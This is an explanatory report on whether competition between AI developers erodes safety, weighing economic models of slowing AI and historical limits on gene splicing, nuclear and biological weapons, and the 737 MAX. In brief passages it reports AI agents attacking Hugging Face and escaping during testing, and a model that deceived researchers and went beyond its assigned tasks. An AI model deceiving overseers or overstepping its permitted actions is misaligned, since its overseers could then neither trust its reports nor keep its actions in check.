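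Under Anthropic's policy, competition can be a reason to do more on safety as well as less. GovAI notes a commitment to match competitors' safeguards when those safeguards are more effective and cost about the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 8, 2026, has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

### When developers held back

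Companies sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage for safety. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI delayed training that included its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The extra monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

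On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. But in internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond the tasks they had given it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

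OpenAI's decision to hold back the model shows that competition does not always override safety, but the company probably gave up less than it might seem. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. A model that deceives its users is also a bad product, and another incident so soon after July would have been embarrassing. *AI #195* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers did not have to wait long for a successor.

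Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to make the model harder to misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot was behind the leading American companies, so the case does not fit the idea that trailing developers always take more risks. But the model it released was still far better at hacking than the previous Kimi model, which had scored only 33%.

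Both cases show that a company in a close race can choose to hold back, but not how much more it would have held back without rivals. Companies also have good reason to publicise their restraint and keep quiet about tests they shortened or skipped, so the public record probably makes them look more careful than they are.

### Does good practice spread?

In Amodei's "race to the top", a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and its rivals copy it to avoid losing staff, customers or public approval. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives an example from hiring. Amodei writes that many people have joined Anthropic because of a particular practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail".

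The mechanism is plausible, especially when researchers are scarce and can choose where to work. However, Amodei has an obvious interest in believing that his company improves the industry, and he does not name a practice or a company in his example, so others cannot check it. He also accepts that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". He acknowledges a tension in his strategy, because a company has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

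Safety frameworks offer a way to test whether competition erodes safety. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI now has one too. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* credits the original proposal to the evaluator METR and also cites international standards and new laws on frontier AI. Both companies may therefore have followed METR, or OpenAI may have acted partly because the law required it.

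A more recent example has the same problem. Anthropic gave outside evaluators access to work inside the company, and OpenAI announced similar arrangements in November 2026. But the White House Accord had already urged the whole industry to take such steps, so OpenAI might have made its arrangements without Anthropic's example.

Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause, which suggests that imitation can spread only some safety practices. A pause is much more expensive than publishing a policy or admitting a few evaluators, and Anthropic concluded that it could not keep such a promise unless its rivals made one too. Its commitment to match better safeguards applies only when they cost about the same. A race to the top may therefore spread practices that attract enough staff and customers to justify their cost, but not those that would slow a developer down most.

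### Separating competition from everything else

The effect of competition on safety is hard to measure because every frontier developer has rivals, so researchers cannot compare the same company with and without them. There are also too few developers to compare statistically, and other things that affect safety change at the same time. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, its newest model reached the most dangerous level of cyber capability in its framework, and the leaders of the biggest American developers called for a slower pace. Any of these could have made OpenAI more cautious, whatever its rivals were doing.

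Safety is hard to measure. Suppose a developer cuts its testing of each model from 12 weeks to six after a rival launches a better product. If the developer has also automated its tests and can run twice as many a week, it does as much testing as before. But if the new model is much more capable, the same amount of testing may no longer be enough. An outsider who knew only the number of weeks could overestimate or underestimate the effect on safety.

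If companies published how long they tested each model, how much computing power and staff time they used for safety, and which problems remained unsolved at release, researchers could check whether safety work declined after a rival's launch and recovered when the pressure eased. The same pattern at several companies would be much better evidence than any single decision.

Experiments could also fill some of the gaps. Researchers could randomly assign players to develop a technology either alone or in competition for the same rewards, and in some groups they could make the danger fall on everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing whether monitoring, liability or a coordinated slowdown can stop players from answering one unsafe move with another.

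### What experts believe

Without such measurements, policymakers rely heavily on expert judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats competitive pressure as a reason developers may put less effort into managing risks. That judgement deserves weight, but the report reviews existing research, so its conclusions can't be much stronger than the studies behind them.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts rated the severity of 24 risks from 1 to 5, each rating only the risks they knew well. "Competitive dynamics" averaged 3.49 and was one of three risks tied for the highest score. The others were dangerous capabilities, and cyberattacks and weapons.

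On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics by 2030 at 16.6% if companies and governments carried on as usual, and at 7% with "pragmatic" and cost-effective safety measures. This was one of the largest drops for any risk in the survey. The experts apparently believed that fairly modest measures could help a great deal, but the survey did not specify the measures, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

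The survey also counted any harm that caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as a catastrophe, a much lower bar than human extinction. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments in which a catastrophe required about 800 million deaths, and probability estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. They describe their own figures as summaries of expert beliefs, which nobody has checked against how often such harms occur.

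The survey's definition of competitive dynamics also assumed that competition makes developers less careful. It described a race in which developers hurry to gain an advantage, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". The experts therefore judged how much harm such a race could do, and they were not asked whether competition has this effect. When all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices.

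## What would be lost by slowing down?

Slowing AI development would postpone its benefits along with its dangers. In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, asked Amodei whether the big risk was really that bad regulation or delay would deprive people of the gains from faster growth. Amodei replied that he understood the stakes, because members of his family had died of diseases that became curable a few years later, but that some of AI's dangers could threaten civilisation. Two economists' models and one philosopher's weigh these losses against each other. Depending on the assumptions, the highest chance of human extinction worth accepting for advanced AI ranges from below 2% to about 97%.

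### The benefits at stake

The largest hopes for AI are in medicine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If AI would eventually prevent just one death in ten, each year's delay in reaching that point would mean about 6.2 million more deaths.

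AI already helps medical research. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Charles Jones, 2023) gives protein folding as an example. A protein's shape largely determines what it does and which drugs can attach to it. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years, but an AI program can now often predict it well in minutes. Faster research doesn't immediately produce cures, because new drugs have to pass long clinical trials. Bostrom therefore doubts that AI just short of superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people) would lower death rates quickly.

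Faster growth would also make people richer. Jones, an economist at Stanford, considers an AI that raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. Someone who spends $56,000 a year, about the American average, would spend $61,600 the next year with 10% growth and $57,120 with 2% growth. If the faster growth started a year late, people would be about 7% poorer at every later date than they would otherwise have been.

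The third benefit is protection from other dangers. Bostrom argues that advanced AI could help counter engineered pathogens and avoid wars. A pause would leave people exposed for longer to those threats and to misuse of existing AI. This benefit is especially hard to estimate because more capable models could also help attackers.

If AI development slowed at the frontier, people would lose the additional good that better models would have done during the delay. They would still have the AI that already exists. During a pause in training, biologists could keep predicting protein shapes, and companies could keep finding new uses for existing models.

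### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In the first of Jones's models, an AI that raises growth to 10% a year also has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. Using the AI for a little longer is worthwhile as long as

yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ growth rate

with the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. At first the left-hand side is 1% × 6, or 6%, which is less than 10%, so the gamble is worth taking. But as people get richer, they have more to lose and less use for extra money. People should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

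How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists often assume that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, so going from $20,000 to $40,000 a year matters as much as going from $40,000 to $80,000. Jones compares this assumption with two others under which the second doubling matters less.

| Each doubling adds | Years of using the AI | Consumption rises to | Total risk of extinction |
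|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the last | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

The answer also depends heavily on the yearly risk. If the risk is 2% instead of 1%, the left-hand side starts at 12%, and people should not use the AI at all under any of the three assumptions. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

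His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting for each of three rewards.

| Each doubling adds | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost as much as the last | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

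In the middle row, unlimited wealth is worth little because well-being has a ceiling. If an average American's life today scores 6, even infinite consumption could raise it only to 7. Reaching 7 at once would justify a risk of up to one in seven, or 14%, if the alternative were to stay at 6 forever. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would supply half of that gain anyway, after discounting, which lowers the acceptable risk to 7%.

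Extra years of life do not lose their value in this way. Halving the death rate in the model doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and a person might reasonably accept a sizeable chance of dying now in exchange. The case for taking large risks with AI therefore depends much more on medical progress than on greater wealth.

Caring more about future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. In the middle row, giving the future much more weight lowers the acceptable risk for unlimited wealth from 7% to 3%, because extinction would then be a greater loss. If the AI would also halve the death rate, the extra weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too. This follows from treating a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. As Jones acknowledges, many people think extinction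 is worse than that, and they would accept less risk.

Both models include only the choice of whether to use the AI and for how long, with no chance to make it safer first. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds the option of a pause for safety work. He also allows for economic growth without AI, and finds that this weakens the case for accepting high risks. Jones's equations suggest that even a small reduction in risk could justify a pause. In the middle row, for an AI with a 3% risk of causing extinction that would only raise growth, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk below about 2.9%. If the AI would also halve the death rate, the delay has to cut the risk below about 2.4%.

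### The price of a 1% risk

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates how much to spend on making AI safer if its development goes ahead. The calculation uses the value of about $10 million that American government agencies place on a life when they write safety rules. This figure reflects what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

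Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth 1% × $10 million, or $100,000 a person. That is more than American output per person in a year, about $85,000. If the danger lies somewhere in the next 20 years, people could spread the payment over that time, at $5,000 a year each. Jones concludes that spending about 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how much risk the money removes.

In the main case of his full model, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in ten years' time, safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

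| Change from the main case | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count as much as one extra generation | 29.5% |

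Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The optimal spending on safety averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, and about two-thirds of the runs justified spending at least 1%. But in a third of them the optimal amount was zero, mostly because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. The least certain part of the model is how much risk a dollar of safety research removes. Jones has no measurement of this, so he assumes a wide range of values.

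Apart from the last row of the table, none of these results requires concern for future generations. In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

A slowdown is another way to pursue safety, in which people give up output instead of money. Jones compares it with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans limited economic activity and gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a death rate of about 0.3%. He claims only that societies have accepted such a loss before, not that it was the right amount. But his calculation supports a slowdown only if slowing down makes AI safer and paying researchers to do more safety work would not achieve the same result at lower cost.

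### Waiting to learn

Delay can also be valuable because people learn more about a technology before they commit to it. Suppose a new technology would add $10 million a year to an industry's output but has a 20% chance of also doing $30 million of harm a year. Everyone will find out in a year whether it does. If the industry can switch back, it should adopt the technology now, because it can expect to gain $4 million in the first year and can drop the technology if the news is bad. If it cannot switch back for ten years, bad news would mean losing $20 million a year for nine more years. Waiting a year would then cost the expected $4 million but avoid an expected loss of $36 million.

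*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) builds this reasoning into a model of a whole economy. Acemoglu also urged caution in his essay on creative destruction. He and Lensman assume a 20% chance that a new technology will at some point prove seriously harmful. If it does, the harm emerges after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using the technology cannot then give it up. The paper suggests schools as an example, because it may be impossible to remove language models from teaching even if they turn out to harm learning.

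Each year without a disaster makes one seem slightly less likely. By their formula, the 20% chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and to 3% after 40. Industries where the technology could do little harm should therefore adopt it first, and the most dangerous uses should wait. In their example, if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, the economy should take about 40 years to adopt the new one fully.

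In the model, full adoption should take almost 60 years if the new technology grows by 3.8% a year. Delaying a better technology means giving up more benefits, but faster growth still favors slower adoption, for two reasons. The model assumes that a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of the total benefit, while an irreversible mistake could lose most of it.

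Private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman note that AI-written disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and profitable for social media companies, so one of the most harmful uses might arrive early. A tax equal to the expected harm that falls on others would correct this. If a disaster would cause damage worth four times an industry's output, and its companies would bear only half of that, the formula with the slower growth rate gives a tax of 71% of output at first, falling to 30% after 20 years without a disaster. If regulators cannot set a different tax for each industry, they can keep the technology out of the most dangerous ones until the risk looks lower.

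Such high taxes follow from a model in which disasters are very damaging, and Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution about their conclusions. They assume that people learn about the danger just as fast whether or not they use the technology. If people instead learn mainly by using it, a few industries should try it early. Their model covers how quickly businesses adopt AI, not how quickly developers make it more capable. A government could follow their advice by keeping AI out of power stations and still let frontier developers train models as fast as they liked.

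Other economists prefer to act after harm occurs. Gans, of the University of Toronto, finds that in many situations liability works better than restrictions imposed beforehand. Liability lets people use a harmless technology without waiting for permission. But it offers little protection against the irreversible harm that makes waiting worthwhile.

### The deaths that delay would not prevent

Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, reaches a very different conclusion by counting lives. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because a person who refuses to play is safe, whereas everyone alive today will die fairly soon without some medical breakthrough. He instead compares humanity to a patient who needs risky surgery for a fatal disease.

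He assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. The result depends on the enormous medical benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

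Few people want to choose between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait while safety improves. In his basic model, about one person in 40 dies during each year of waiting. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best delays:

| Yearly fall in risk from safety work | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of what remains | None | None | None | 14 years |
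| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the second row, the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, so waiting a year lowers it to 18% and two more people in every hundred survive the launch. But about 2.5 in every hundred die during that year, and two of those would have survived an immediate launch. The gain and the loss nearly cancel out, so the best delay is short. A long wait is also unnecessary when safety work is very fast, and waiting is pointless when it is very slow.

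If people care 3% less about each further year in the future, the best wait with a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress rises from eight months to 2.6 years. A separate breakthrough against ageing would also lengthen the best wait, because most people alive now could then expect to see a later and safer launch. But if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, people should generally wait less.

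Delay harms some people more than others. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from taking a risk and less time to wait for the risk to fall. Jones similarly finds that poorer people have more reason to take risks for higher incomes. Healthy, well-paid supporters of a pause should take this seriously, because someone else may die as a result of the delay.

The main objection to Bostrom's calculation is that it counts only people who are already alive. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the calculation puts the best launch date 9.4 years away, when the risk is still about 19%. Someone who cared about future generations might find that far too high. Bostrom sets that viewpoint aside and writes that his analysis does not support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless treats the paper as a case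 for speeding up AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

The calculation also assumes that success would bring rejuvenation to everyone. A safe superintelligence might be available only to rich countries, or ageing might be harder to reverse than Bostrom hopes. Either would reduce the number of lives lost to a delay.

### What people would do with the extra time

Bostrom's table suggests that how long a delay is worthwhile depends largely on how fast safety improves during it. Amodei gives this as his reason for changing his mind about a pause. When others proposed one in 2023, he thought it made little sense because nobody could say what researchers would do with the time. Models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or cheating. Studying them to learn how to control later systems seemed to him like studying human psychology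 by experimenting on bacteria.

By September 2026 he thought current models offered an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used it for safety research. It would also give the public more time to debate how to use AI. But he also worries about waiting, because he thinks that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

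If Amodei is right about the value of an extra year or two, his position is closer to Bostrom's than it looks. If the risk is 20% and good safety work would halve it each year, the best delay in Bostrom's basic model is 2.6 years, even though the model counts only people alive today. They would disagree more if safety research turned out to be slow, because Bostrom would then lose most of his reason for waiting.

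Others think a year or two is much too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, even with AI helping with the research. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* adds that AI systems still need time to do safety research. The delays companies have accepted are far shorter. Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*.

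Extra time does not guarantee extra safety work. A developer could spend a pause improving its products or saving up ideas for a faster start afterwards, and the next model would arrive later but be no safer. Bostrom also warns that badly written rules could produce "safety theater", in which staff fill in forms instead of reducing risks. And if a pause came too early to achieve anything, people might refuse a later one that would have helped.

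He therefore recommends moving quickly until developers have a system capable of superintelligence, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after that point, because researchers could test the real system and use it to help them. They could also base the length of the pause on the test results, launching soon if the system kept passing and waiting if it kept failing.

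Bostrom's advice fits Amodei's view that researchers learn more from advanced models than from primitive ones. But following it is riskier if a system can do serious harm before launch, and OpenAI's agents escaped in July during the kind of testing Bostrom wants developers to do. Recursive self-improvement could also make the last stage very short, leaving people little time to notice they should stop.

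A pause might make the next step more dangerous. If chip factories keep working while training stops, computing power builds up, and developers can use it all at once when the pause ends. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run doubles every six months. After a two-year pause, the next model could use 16 times as much as the last one. Nobody would have been able to learn from the models in between, and Bostrom thinks such a jump could be riskier than steady progress.

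While training is limited, developers could use their spare computing power for safety experiments or to serve customers. They would probably buy fewer chips if they expected a long pause. But they could quickly move their computing power back to training, so how a limit ends matters as much as how long it lasts. A rule that let training runs double once a year would still leave developers with four times the permitted computing power after two years. If the rule then ended suddenly, they could make their training runs four times larger at once. A limit on the size of each increase would prevent this if it stayed in force until developers had used up the surplus.

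## What do limits on other dangerous technologies show?

People have often tried to limit a dangerous technology while laboratories, companies or states were competing to develop it. Some limits lasted for decades, and others failed almost at once. Their history gives some idea of which limits rivals are likely to keep to, though it can't settle what to do about AI.

### Gene splicing

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut genes out of one organism and join them to the DNA of another, making recombinant DNA. Most of them worked in universities and competed for discoveries rather than money, but the competition could still be harsh. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991) describes how a young virologist hesitated to share viruses he thought might be hazardous, and how James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, listed ways to force him to hand them over.

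Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to splice bacterial genes into a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. A colleague warned him that the result might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and Berg put off that part of the work. In July 1974, a committee he led asked scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment, though most other research could continue. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself.

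About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 and voted to resume work with safeguards. Only four or five people, including Watson, opposed the final statement. Within a day, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories funded by the NIH.

Full guidelines followed in 1976. They matched the precautions to the danger, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The lowest level, P1, required only normal laboratory practice, while P4 required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Some experiments also had to use bacteria weakened so that, on average, only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

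Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* reports no known violations of the voluntary halt, even though nobody inspected laboratories. The halt was easier to follow because it lasted only about seven months and covered few experiments. A scientist who broke it would also have struggled to gain from the discovery, since getting credit meant publishing the experiment and so revealing the violation. NIH could withhold grants from anyone who disobeyed the later guidelines. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, but none became law.

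Commercial competition soon put more strain on the rules. In early 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing a Harvard group to copy the rat gene for insulin. The San Francisco team used a ring of DNA that the NIH committee had approved but the agency's director had not yet certified. Axel Ullrich, a member of the team, seems to have misunderstood the rule at first. He learned of the problem on February 4 but did not destroy the bacteria until mid-March, after the experiment had worked. He then repeated it with certified material, which later turned out to be less safe than the material it replaced. The laboratory's leaders did not mention the breach when they announced their success in May, and a journalist revealed it in September.

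Other teams obeyed the rules and looked for ways around them. Experiments with natural human genes required a P4 laboratory, and almost all of those belonged to the military. *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (Stern, 1995) describes how the Harvard team borrowed a military laboratory in England, while Ullrich went to France, where the rules were slightly looser. Genentech, a start-up, built the human insulin gene from chemicals instead. The rules did not cover synthetic genes, so its scientists could work in a leased warehouse, and they were the first to make human insulin.

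Stern also credits Genentech's narrow focus on a product, so the gap in the rules was not the only reason it won. But the case counts against Andreessen's warning that regulation protects established companies, because here regulation helped a newcomer. It also shows that competitors can move towards whatever a rule doesn't cover. A rule that covered AI training runs above a certain size might push developers towards methods that need only smaller runs.

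NIH did not substantially relax its rules on recombinant DNA research until the end of 1978, when experience had made the danger look small. Berg wrote in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. This makes it hard to know whether the limits prevented any harm. The limits do show that competing scientists can stop before they have proof of danger, and that strict rules can later be relaxed.

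Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's real legacy is the idea that scientists can govern themselves. Berg himself doubted that the approach would work as well for later controversies, in which people often had money at stake or disagreed about basic values. Frontier developers have far more money at stake than the biologists of 1974 did. They also do not depend on government grants, so a government would need another way to enforce its rules.

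### Nuclear weapons

In 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union was hurrying to build its own. American officials proposed an international authority that would own or control the materials and factories needed for a bomb. Inspectors would have less to check because countries would no longer run the dangerous work themselves. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations, added that violators should face "immediate and certain" punishment that no country could veto.

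The Soviet Union wanted to ban atomic bombs first and discuss enforcement afterwards. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the United States refused to give up its weapons without adequate controls, partly because it feared Soviet troops in Europe. Each government wanted the other to take the first serious risk. Ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's proposals in December 1946, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

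Better wording would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which Stalin approved a call for permanent international inspections, more than a year after he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet negotiator, later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew President Truman would not either. If he was right, each side preferred to have the bomb whatever the other did, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and inspections alone could not have changed that preference.

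The two countries later limited nuclear tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, spreading radioactive fallout far beyond the test sites. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) cites an American government study that tentatively linked the fallout to more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

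All three countries stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated, and the informal halt lasted nearly three years. It ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. The nuclear powers, which by then included France, carried out a record 178 tests in 1962. A pause can therefore last for years without a treaty and still end in a burst of activity. A pause in AI training might end the same way if developers had been stockpiling computing power.

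The negotiators disagreed mostly about underground tests, which were hard to distinguish from earthquakes using instruments. The United States first wanted to inspect 20 suspicious events a year on Soviet territory. It later lowered this to eight or ten, and President Kennedy was willing to consider five or six, but the Soviet Union never offered more than three. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, feared spying, and wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Fudenberg and Koh's models of AI races suggest why this concern matters, since an inspection may reveal how strong a competitor is as well as whether it is keeping a promise.

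The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty banned only nuclear tests that other countries could detect from a distance, which were those in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Negotiators finished it in ten days. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, conclude that it achieved its main purpose of greatly reducing fallout, although France and China did not sign and kept testing above ground until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

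The treaty did much less to slow the arms race. Kennedy had won the support of his military chiefs by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests. Kimball and Boese say that the treaty removed the most visible part of the arms race, which weakened public pressure for a complete ban. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, gives the treaty some credit for slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, because underground tests cost much more. But China tested its first bomb only a year later.

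In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missiles too. The Soviet Union had been adding about 200 land-based long-range missiles a year. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, a five-year agreement froze the number of underground launch silos at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. It also capped the number of launch tubes on submarines. A separate treaty limited defences against missiles, because if one side improved its defences, the other might have built more missiles in response.

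Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had to admit inspectors. The Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* explains that each side relied on its own "national technical means" and promised not to interfere with the other's or hide things from them. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* points out that the phrase was a polite name for equipment such as spy satellites. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that broke the treaty on missile defences. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

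However, the agreement on missiles limited launchers, not warheads. A country with 1,000 silos and one warhead on each missile can hit 1,000 targets. If it puts three warheads on each missile, it can hit 3,000 without building another silo. The United States was already fitting multiple warheads when it signed, and the Soviet Union later did the same. A fixed limit on computing power for AI could have a similar weakness. If researchers halved the computing power needed for a given capability every year, then after three years developers could stay within the limit and build a model that would have needed eight times as much computing power when the limit began.

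### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began to sign in 1972, went further than either nuclear agreement. It banned the development, production and possession of a whole class of weapons, but it provided no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992, after defectors had described the programme to Western governments.

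Ken Alibek, a senior manager at Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only after visiting their former weapons sites in 1991. The United States had not been cheating, but without inspections its restraint could not reassure people like Alibek. This is the problem of trust in an assurance game, although Soviet leaders might have wanted the weapons even if they had trusted the United States.

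Inspections would have been difficult because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a small laboratory looks much the same from the air whatever it makes. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose commercial and military secrets. AI companies could raise the same objections to inspections of their models.

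### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing and Airbus were competing under a regulator when Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 in December 2010. American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, said the next summer that it would order hundreds of Airbus jets. Boeing decided within weeks to put new engines on its old 737 instead of spending years designing a new aircraft.

The engines were larger and sat further forward, which could tip the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down automatically. The software relied on one sensor, so a fault in that sensor could trigger it repeatedly. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators, and it left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had delegated many of its safety checks to Boeing employees.

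One 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In 2020, the U.S. House transportation committee concluded that pressure to compete with Airbus had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. The committee also found that Boeing had withheld important information from the FAA, and that the regulator had failed in its oversight.

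This is better evidence that competition can erode safety than anything outsiders know about AI companies, because investigators obtained internal messages and could question the people involved. But Airbus was in the same competition and did not make the same mistake, so Boeing's management and the weak checks mattered too. The case also suggests that reducing an industry to two companies doesn't make it safe, since Boeing and Airbus already dominated the market for large passenger jets.

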